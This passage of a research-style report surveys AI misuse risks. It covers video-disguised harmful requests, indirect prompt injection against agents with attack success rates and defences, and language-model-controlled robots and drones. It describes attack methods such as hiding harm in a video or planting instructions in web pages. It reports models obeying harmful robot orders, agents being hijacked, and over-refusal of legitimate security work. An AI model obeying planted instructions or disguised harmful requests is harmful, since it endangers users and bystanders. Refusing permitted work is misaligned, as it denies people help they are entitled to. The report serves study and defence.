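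Flaws may stay open longer when a model refuses a defender's request. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser, which Google has fixed, and more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, an early customer, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional attempts. His comment appeared in OpenAI's announcement, so it probably describes one of the better results.

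Varying access by type of user still seems better than giving everyone the same model. If OpenAI removed the restrictions for everyone, it would also help attackers, but applying them without exception would prevent repairs like the one to Chrome. Varying access mainly disadvantages people who can't easily show that their work is authorised. Individuals can apply to Daybreak, but a volunteer who maintains a free program may have no employer or client to vouch for them, even if thousands of companies depend on that program.

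## Harmful instructions carried by videos and web pages

GTG-1002 got help from Claude by splitting its attacks into requests that looked harmless. A request can also look harmless because the user puts the harmful part in a video and types an innocent question. Outsiders can plant harmful instructions in a web page or email, and an honest user's assistant may carry them out. A safeguard that checks only what the user types will miss both the video and the planted instructions.

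### Innocent questions about harmful videos

*Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,132 generated ten-second videos in 13 categories, including violent crime, privacy and elections. It pairs each video with two questions, making 2,264 pairs. One question is openly harmful. The other asks for the same thing but refers to the video instead of using the harmful words, so it looks harmless to anyone who can't see the clip.

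The researchers tested 24 models and had another model rate how harmful each answer was. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 39.1% of the openly harmful questions and 67.2% of the harmless-looking ones, and all 24 did worse on the harmless-looking ones. The table gives the attack success rate for seven of the models.

| Model | Openly harmful question (%) | Harmless-looking question (%) |
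|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.9 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 22.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 25.4 | 78.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B (open-weight) | 28.4 | 68.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B (open-weight) | 67.0 | 79.9 |

The lowest rates are the least certain. Liu and colleagues compared the rating model with human judges and found that it had wrongly marked 12.3% of the harmless answers as harmful, so some of Claude's few recorded failures may have been harmless answers.

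Some of the failures also matter little. Models did worst on specialised advice, which the researchers call a generally low-risk category, giving harmful answers to 73.7% of the open questions and 80.2% of the disguised ones. But this category makes up only 8.5% of the questions, and leaving it out would lower the averages only to about 36% for open questions and 66% for disguised ones. For violent crime, models gave harmful answers to 17.4% of the open questions and 46.7% of the disguised ones.

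The weakness seems to come mostly from images in general rather than from movement. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave harmful answers to 66.9% of the harmless-looking questions when given a single video frame and 77.2% when given 64 frames.

Larger models were not safer. Across the three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, the rate for harmless-looking questions rose slightly with size, from 68.7% to 74.0%. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 video models on safety, privacy and other qualities in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, and also found that larger models did not always do better. Closed models generally did better than open-weight ones, and Claude 4 Sonnet came first. Newer models have since replaced most of those in both studies, and there appear to be no public results on Video-SafetyBench for the leading models of late 2026.

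### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might answer these questions because it doesn't recognise what the video shows, in which case better vision would solve the problem. But if it recognises the harm and answers anyway, better vision would only make its answers more useful to the person asking.

Liu and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. A video model is usually built on a language model that was trained to refuse harmful requests in text, and this training may not fully carry over to visual input.

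*V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on six fairly small open-weight models, using 5,020 videos from three collections, including Video-SafetyBench. It presented the questions in four ways, with and without the video. The table shows the results averaged across the six models.

| What the model received | Harmful answers (%) | Refusals (%) | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
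| Openly harmful question, no video | 14.2 | 77.0 | 8.8 |
| Harmless-looking question, no video | 12.4 | 41.5 | 46.2 |
| Openly harmful question and harmful video | 35.8 | 53.0 | 11.1 |
| Harmless-looking question and harmful video | 48.3 | 14.2 | 37.4 |

The third row is perhaps the most surprising. Adding a harmful video to an openly harmful question more than doubled the share of harmful answers, even though the question's wording was the same and the video gave the model more evidence of bad intent.

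The models mostly identified what the videos showed. They averaged 91% accuracy on factual questions, such as how many people were in a room or whether a weapon was visible. These questions didn't test whether the models could identify harmful intent, so Zhang and colleagues tested that separately on 300 of the videos. The models' answers matched the reference at least partly in 90% of cases. A partial match is a lenient standard, but poor recognition is unlikely to explain a refusal rate as low as 14%.

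Zhang and colleagues then looked for a sign of refusal inside the models. As a model processes a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these states over requests the model refused and over requests it did not, and treated the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". They then measured how far each new request moved the model's state in that direction. In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless-looking question moved the state less than harmful text alone did.

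This fits the theory, but the score does not reliably predict what a model does. InternVL3.5-8B scored much higher on harmful questions with a video than on the same questions without one (30.2 against 3.7). A higher score should mean more refusals, but the model gave harmful answers about four times as often with the video. The finding that these models recognise harm without refusing is fairly solid, but the explanation of why this happens inside them is more tentative.

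### A remedy that may refuse too much

Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. They instructed the model to consider the video and the question together, to treat the request as harmful if there was any realistic chance of harm, and to refuse when unsure. The rate of harmful answers to the harmless-looking questions fell from 48.33% to 0.80%, and to 0.09% when they added eight worked examples.

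The study doesn't measure how many harmless requests the remedy would block, because every test video was harmful. The refusal rate rose from 14% to 81%, and to 87% with the examples. InternVideo2.5-8B refused all 2,510 requests once it had the examples, but a program that refused everything would get the same score. All eight examples end in a refusal, so none of them shows a case in which the model should help.

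A proper test would use the same instructions with harmless videos that contain alarming things, such as a cooking lesson with knives or a news report about a shooting.

With the new instructions alone, one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refused only 37% of the harmful requests and answered nearly all the rest safely. It may therefore be possible to prevent most of the harm without constant refusals.

The wording of such instructions, or the choice of model, seems to matter a lot. When Liu and colleagues told InternVL2.5-78B to avoid harmful content, the attack success rate on their videos fell by only 17.2%.

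### Why an agent obeys a web page

When an outsider plants the instructions, the attack is a prompt injection. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking.

The attack is possible because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but only training leads the model to treat the parts differently, and nothing guarantees that it will. A well-designed database program, by contrast, receives commands and data separately, so a customer's name cannot run as a command.

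A model can't ignore every instruction it reads, because many ordinary tasks, such as the expense-claim task in OSWorld 2.0, depend on them. The model has to judge which instructions its user would want it to follow, and an attacker will try to make a planted instruction look like one of these.

Models differ widely in this judgement. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tracked planted text through 950 runs of agents based on five leading models. The text reached the model in every run, so the differences in safety arose entirely after that point.

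Access to tools makes a bad judgement much more harmful. If a chatbot without tools follows a planted instruction in an email, the user gets a misleading summary. An agent with access to the mailbox might forward private messages to a stranger. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed that an attacker could extract data this way without the user clicking anything.

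### How often the attacks succeed

The largest public test was a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Participants had to hijack an AI agent and keep the user from noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least some of the time. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also describe the results.

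Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark from 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Anthropic used it in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The success rates against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were higher, at 3.1% and 20.0%.

Fixed collections of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can invent new ones. Anthropic therefore also used attackers that adapt to the model's responses. These attackers made 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten per scenario in web browsing. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Both models reasoned at length before acting.

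| Setting and model | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
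| Browsing, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browsing, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The attack success rate is much lower when counted by attempt than by scenario. In coding, fewer than one attempt in 170 worked against Opus 5 without added safeguards, but an attacker who kept trying still succeeded in about a third of the scenarios.

Anthropic argues that these tests are harder on the model than real life, since real attackers don't know exactly what they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt. This is reasonable, but the coding test also favors Opus 5 in one way, because its automated attacker was trained on earlier models. An attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might do better.

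The Decoder reported the browsing result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3%. This result also depends on Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which a company building its own agent on the model may not have.

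Still, models have become more resistant to these attacks. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers given 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in computer use succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By July, attackers with the same number of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios, though the two tests may not have been identical.

Other developers have published less. A VentureBeat comparison in spring 2026 found that OpenAI gave a single score based on known attacks and that Google gave no rate for prompt injection. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections (about one in 35 succeeded) and 99.99% of direct attempts (one in 10,000 succeeded).

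Independent results became available in December 2026, when Gray Swan launched a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, with Anthropic's models close behind. At the other extreme, attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro failed 64.7% of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

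Gray Swan also works with the developers it ranks, but it says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company also keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

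### A 1% success rate over 10,000 exposures

If a planted instruction works 1% of the time and agents read it 10,000 times, it will hijack an agent 100 times on average. If each exposure were independent of the others, the chance that every attempt would fail is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, which is effectively zero. A model that resists 99% of attacks can therefore sound safe and still leave a criminal with many victims.

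Results for an earlier model show that exposures are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt at a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once 38% of the time, and 100 attempts 99% of the time. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. The attack seems to fail in some situations however often it is repeated, and to succeed quickly in others.

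This helps a user facing one persistent attacker, but it could make attacks more dangerous for users as a group. Thousands of people use the same model, and it may react similarly each time it reads the same page. Suppose 10,000 agents each read 100 planted pages. In the extreme case, 99 pages would hijack no agents and one would hijack all of them. The average would still be 100 hijacked agents per page, but the worst outcome would be far worse. An attacker who first tested pages on their own account could publish only the one that worked.

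The 10,000 exposures count only the times an agent reads a page that contains an attack. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack, agents would have to read 100 million pages to reach that many exposures. None of these tests measures how common planted instructions are on the real web, so they can't show how many people are likely to lose money or data.

### What each defence gives up

Training is the least intrusive defence, because the user doesn't notice it. A developer attacks its own model many times and trains it to ignore the planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses so that the company could fix them before release. Better training is probably the main reason that Opus 5 resisted these attacks so much more than Opus 4.8 without added safeguards.

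Training can also make a model too cautious. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor but refused more legitimate cybersecurity requests. In a later Anthropic test, Sonnet 5 completed 91.55% of such requests, compared with 99.82% for Opus 5. These requests came from users, so training against planted instructions may not have caused the refusals. Opus 5 also shows that a model can be both robust and helpful. But even the best-trained model sometimes fails, and nobody can predict exactly when.

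Filters add a separate check. Anthropic's probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the strongest mode, a second classifier inspects the action the model is about to take, so an attack has to get past both. The benefit depends heavily on the quality of the safeguards. In an earlier browsing test by Anthropic, the old safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

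The filters require extra computing and raise some false alarms. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports how many attacks the filters stop but not how much harmless work they interrupt. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack and a filter wrongly flagged one clean page in 1,000, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real attack. That may be acceptable if a false alarm only makes the agent skip a page, but not if it stops an hour's work.

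Asking the user to confirm actions can stop an attack that fools both the model and the filters. It works well for rare and important steps, such as a payment. It can't work for every step, because an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and people who see too many requests will start approving them without reading.

The confirmation request also has to show what will happen. If a hijacked agent writes the request, it can describe a transfer to a stranger as a routine refund. The separate program that carries out the tool calls should therefore display the actual recipient and amount.

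The strictest defence limits what an agent may do after it has read untrusted content. For example, once the agent has opened an outside web page, the program running it could block it from sending email until the user starts a new task. The program could also have a copy of the model without any tools read the page and pass on only a few fixed items, such as a date and a price. These limits hold even if the planted instruction fools the model, because the program enforces them.

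These limits also take away some of the most useful things an agent can do. An assistant that can't send anything after reading a web page can't look up a restaurant and then email the address to a friend. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user, but many people want an assistant that can do both. The limits don't prevent every harm either, since a planted instruction could still change the price or date that the reading copy passes on.

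Strict limits therefore seem best for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money, deleting files or giving private data to a stranger. For ordinary browsing, training and filters may be enough with the most robust models, because a mistake does little harm. A company that runs a model such as Nemotron on its own servers can't rely much on the model's judgement, given a failure rate of 94.3% within 15 attempts, so it would have to add its own filters or let the agent do far less.

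## Robots directed by language models

A hijacked software agent can empty someone's bank account, but a language model connected to a robot can physically injure them. Most such robots are still slow and unreliable, and there appears to be no well-documented case of someone using one to injure another person. The evidence comes mainly from laboratory tests, in which many models carried out harmful orders.

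### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove" into motor commands. It usually starts as a vision-language model, which already connects words with pictures. Its developer then trains it on recordings of robots at work, often steered remotely by a person. Each recording pairs camera images with the robot's next movements.

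A typical command to a robot arm consists of seven numbers. Three move the gripper, three turn it, and one opens or closes it. Some models choose each number from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next word. Others start with random numbers and refine them into a short series of commands, using a method related to the diffusion in video generators. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

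These models work best on short tasks, so a planning model often splits longer tasks into steps for them. If asked to clear a table, the planning model might write "pick up the cup", then "carry it to the sink", and send each step once the previous one looks complete. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version in which the robot has a fixed list of actions and a language model estimates how likely each one is to advance the task.

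A language model can also supervise a robot's movements. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic by Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), language models could accept, change or replace each command that MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, proposed for a simulated arm in a kitchen. On 40 standard tasks, every language model did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because some overrode commands that would have worked. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself, Claude Mythos Preview managed a significant share.

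When the language models steered the arm without the movement model MolmoAct, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. A safety test of a language model on its own can therefore badly understate what it could do with a competent movement model attached.

### Why robotics trails software

Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written. Nobody had kept a similar record of the forces in people's hands during tasks such as buttoning a shirt, so robot developers have to collect most of their data themselves. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the company Physical Intelligence trained one model on data from about 104 homes. The robot could then tidy bedrooms in homes it had not seen, though it often needed more than one attempt. Most demonstrations are much more limited,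 showing a robot trained for one task in one place.

Response time is another obstacle. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands per second, or one every 12 milliseconds. The language models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, at least 200 times too slowly, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models generated each command. A ready-made walking controller avoids much of this problem by keeping the robot upright while the language model only steers. An arm bolted to a table doesn't have to balance, so it can stay still between commands.

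The cost of hardware also slows research. Each robot costs thousands of dollars and someone has to pick it up when it falls, whereas a developer can run thousands of software agents at once and restart any that crash. Rivière and Denain give a price of $13,500 for the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 for a machine that unloads heavy boxes.

Errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If the failures are independent and any one of them ruins the job, the chance of finishing is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. To finish the job 95% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time.

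A robot that notices its mistakes can do far better. If it could retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance, only one step in 400 would fail twice, and it would finish the 20 steps about 95% of the time. But *LabRobFail* found in tests of laboratory robots that noticing a mistake is difficult. Some mistakes also allow no second attempt, such as dropping a glass that shatters.

### Project Fetch

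Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a language model helps people who are new to robotics. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers into two teams of four and gave each team a robot dog, a Unitree Go2 that cost $16,900 according to dev.ua's *Anthropic's Claude can now control a robot dog*. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet and its own skills.

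The teams had a day to make the dog fetch a beach ball. They warmed up without Claude, using the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their computers to the dog, get data from its camera and its lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), and write their own program for steering it. Finally, they had to program the dog to find and fetch the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. Neither team completed the last task. The Claude team's robot dog could find the ball, walk up to it and push it around, but couldn't bring it back. On the four programming tasks that both teams completed, the Claude team took 181 minutes and the other team took 361.

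Claude helped most with connecting to the robot dog. The team without Claude believed some incorrect information online and gave up on the easiest method until the organisers gave it a hint. Once connected to the camera, though, this team wrote its steering program faster than the Claude team. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

With only two teams, chance could explain the result. If Claude had made no difference, the team that had it would still have finished ahead about half the time. One person who was good with hardware could have decided the contest, and that person was equally likely to be on either team. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it probably slowed them more than it would most people, although the hint narrowed the gap between the teams.

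The observers saw Claude help its team past particular obstacles, which is decent evidence of some uplift, meaning a gain over what people could already do. The trial can't support a general claim that Claude halves the time such work takes.

### The same tasks without the people

Before the trial, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, but the model got stuck trying to connect to the robot dog. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch: Phase two*. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the initial prompt and approved the model's commands. The times for Opus 4.7 are averages over three runs.

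| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| All five timed tasks | Not completed | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Three trials with one type of robot is a small sample, but the times varied little, and luck is unlikely to explain a nineteenfold difference. A beginner no longer needs much skill to connect a popular robot and get it moving if it has plenty of documentation online.

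Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the robot dog to fetch the ball. Its program could move the dog behind the ball and push, but couldn't control where the ball rolled. People steering the dog by hand learned to control the ball with some practice, because they could see it drifting and correct the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the dog to fetch by itself, and Ilie and colleagues think Claude could do the same with more time and supporting software.

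### A drone that follows a person

Much of the skill a robot needs for a harmless task like fetching a ball is also needed to follow someone. *Project Pilot*, by Anthropic and Andon Labs, tested whether 15 models could make a drone find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs, which ran the tests, divided the task into five parts: mapping the office from video, working out where the drone is, flying between rooms, recognising the person from a photograph, and keeping up with them. The company wrote its own software for each part with the help of coding agents, and a model passed if it did at least as well as this software.

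The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed four parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but its average result passed only three. It was weakest at mapping, where it reached about 47% of the standard. On a real drone, Fable 5 followed the person more closely than Andon Labs' software did, but it couldn't get from room to room. Errors in its map caused errors in its position, and it flew at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

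A stalker could get a drone to follow someone with help from a model that can't do the whole job alone. Andon Labs' staff, who know AI but are not full-time roboticists, got the complete system working with AI assistance. The drone cost $100, according to OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*. In the tests, the drone flew slowly on one office floor with few people, so following someone on a crowded street would be harder.

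### How far robots had come in 2026

When Rivière and Denain surveyed the field in February 2026, robots were much better at moving around than at handling objects. They were already delivering food in several cities and inspecting underwater equipment. An error of ten centimetres rarely matters when a robot is crossing a room, but it ruins an attempt to pick up a glass.

Robots handled objects well mainly in warehouses, where the owner can arrange everything to suit the robot. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. Robots were less reliable at household tasks. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, and no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen after a meal.

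Humanoid robots have done some factory and warehouse work. The US company Figure showed one sorting packages for an hour, and says it was 95% accurate and about four times slower than an average worker. CATL, a Chinese battery manufacturer, claims 99% reliability for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. Rivière and Denain found that a human shape is rarely the best one for industrial work. Anthropic has since estimated that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of those tasks.

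General-purpose language models are further behind at steering robots. In a study published in July, Berman and colleagues asked several models to walk a real Go2 once around an office corridor, and all of them failed. In another test, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the glass until someone stopped it. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up after a fall. Newer models may do better, but there appear to be no public results from these tests for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

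### Harmless words in a dangerous room

During Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot dog to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team was sitting at a table less than five metres away, and an organiser grabbed the dog and switched it off before it hit anyone. The same order would have been safe in an empty warehouse, so a filter that checked only its wording could not have caught the danger.

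Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models can recognise this kind of danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first, which based some of its questions on injury reports from US hospitals. A language model made questions harder by adding a fact that reversed the correct answer. For instance, handing someone a hot coffee is normally fine, but not if the person is a small child.

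*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the ASIMOV safety benchmark, with 319 written scenes, 287 short generated videos and 164 images. On the written scenes, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging whether a proposed action would make things safer or more dangerous, with the top models scoring about 74%.

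Models also recognised risks less well in video than in text. The gap in accuracy was 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Opus 4.1, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's models wrote and generated the videos, which may have given Gemini an advantage. A robot that reacts a second too late may be no help. When asked to name the last moment at which someone could still prevent the injury, Gemini came within half a second in 56% of the videos.

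The images tested whether a model respects its robot's physical limits. A model might be told that its robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms, and then have to point to the objects it can safely pick up. Models broke such rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The researchers had put something forbidden in every image, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen would presumably break fewer rules. Further training helped a lot. After training on only 200 examples, a Google robotics model broke the rules less often than any of the major models.

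Most of these failures would lead to accidents rather than misuse, but they also matter for misuse because a model that doesn't recognise that an order is dangerous is unlikely to refuse it.

### Orders that are openly harmful

In a 2025 study in the International Journal of Social Robotics, Azeem and colleagues tested several highly rated models on instructions a person might give a robot. The models accepted some that were dangerous, violent or unlawful, such as taking away people's mobility aids. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

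A model failed the test if it failed even once, because the researchers treat any robot that fails a safety test as unfit for use until someone finds and fixes the cause. That standard is reasonable for a machine that might remove someone's wheelchair, but the results don't show how often models obey such orders. The study also found that models discriminated without being asked to. For example, they labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied".

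In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models control of a simulated robot in a hospital room and issued 270 harmful orders, 30 in each of nine categories. Each model read a written description of the room and either planned the robot's actions or refused. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

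The models' average violation rate was 54.4%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Models refused plainly destructive orders more readily than plausible-sounding ones, such as changing the settings on a medical device or delaying an emergency response. Extra training on medical material did not significantly improve overall safety. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt reduced violations only modestly among the least safe models.

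Some of the orders are clearly harmful, such as pushing a patient out of bed, but others are less clearly so. One tells the robot to increase the oxygen from a life-support machine, which a nurse might legitimately want. The model cannot know who is speaking, so part of the 54.4% reflects missing information rather than a willingness to cause harm. Nakao and Takemoto also checked only 45 of the nearly 20,000 judgements by hand.

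Errors in visual perception can't explain these results, because the models were given a text description of the room. Refusal training seems to carry over imperfectly to plans for a robot, as it does to questions about videos. Research that Nakao and Takemoto cite also indicates that people can manipulate models that control robots into harmful physical actions.

### Limits in the machine

A separate controller can cap how fast a robot moves and how hard it pushes, whatever command it receives, so the limits work even if the language model has misunderstood everything. At a quarter of its speed, the robot dog in Project Fetch would have covered 1.25 metres instead of 5 metres in five seconds. It would also have had a sixteenth of the kinetic energy, which rises with the square of speed.

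Industrial robots have had such limits for years. Jindal and colleagues drew on several international standards, including ISO/TS 15066, which gives guidance on limiting the force of robots that work beside people. An emergency stop is cruder because it only halts the machine, and someone has to reach it in time.

These limits do little to prevent harm that requires no force. In Nakao and Takemoto's hospital, they would make it harder for a robot to shove a patient or smash equipment. But a slow, gentle robot could still steal drugs, give a patient someone else's medicine or display private records on a television. An emergency stop would not help when a robot does harm by failing to respond to an alarm, because it would only keep the robot still.

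These quieter harms require other protections. A drug cabinet can require a staff card, and the program that passes commands to the robot can block access to certain rooms or devices, just as a program can block an agent's tool calls. These restrictions are more dependable than the model's refusals, but they make the robot less useful. They would not stop an owner who is determined to misuse the robot and able to replace its software.

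### The EU's machinery rules and the pledge against arming robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Like the directive, it requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use and to fit most machines with an emergency stop. The regulation adds rules for connected machines and for those that learn. The control system must withstand foreseeable attempts by outsiders to create a hazard, and a machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and area of movement.

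An independent body will have to assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their behaviour. A manufacturer can avoid some of this burden, and make the design safer, by keeping the safety functions in simple, fixed software and leaving the planning to the language model.

The regulation places duties mainly on the businesses that make and sell machines. It can make a robot harder to hijack and less dangerous when it goes wrong, but using a compliant robot to frighten a neighbour is a matter for the criminal law.

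In October 2022 six robot manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or help others to do so. They also said they would review customers' intended uses when possible. But the pledge is voluntary, and a manufacturer has little control over a robot after someone resells it.

It also can't affect people who build their own machines. In January 2025, OpenAI cut off the access of a developer who had connected its technology to a motorised rifle that responded to spoken commands. OpenAI could not have done this if the developer had used an open-weight model.

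### Will high prices keep misuse rare?

Most criminals currently have little reason to use a robot. A person is faster and can handle unfamiliar objects, while Figure's humanoid robot costs $130,000. If robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of physical tasks in ordinary jobs, few thieves will save money by using one. A robot left at the scene may also carry a serial number and a record of its movements.

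But criminals would pay to avoid being at the scene, which the comparison with ordinary jobs leaves out. Robots are also no longer very expensive. Unitree's G1 humanoid costs less than the robot dog in Project Fetch did, and 1X sells its household humanoid, Neo, for $20,000 or rents it for $500 a month. One Neo costs as much as 200 of the $100 drones.

Some people who misuse robots won't have to buy one. A hacker can take over someone else's robot. Azeem and colleagues also point to domestic abuse, in which a partner could use a household robot to watch or intimidate someone. The couple may have bought the robot for chores such as laundry, so its price would hardly deter the abuser. The risk in these cases depends on how many homes have a robot, and cheaper robots would increase that number.

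The argument from cost is therefore strongest for robots with arms, which are expensive and still clumsy outside controlled settings, and it probably holds for them for the next few years. It is much weaker for drones, which are already cheap and can do harm without touching anyone.
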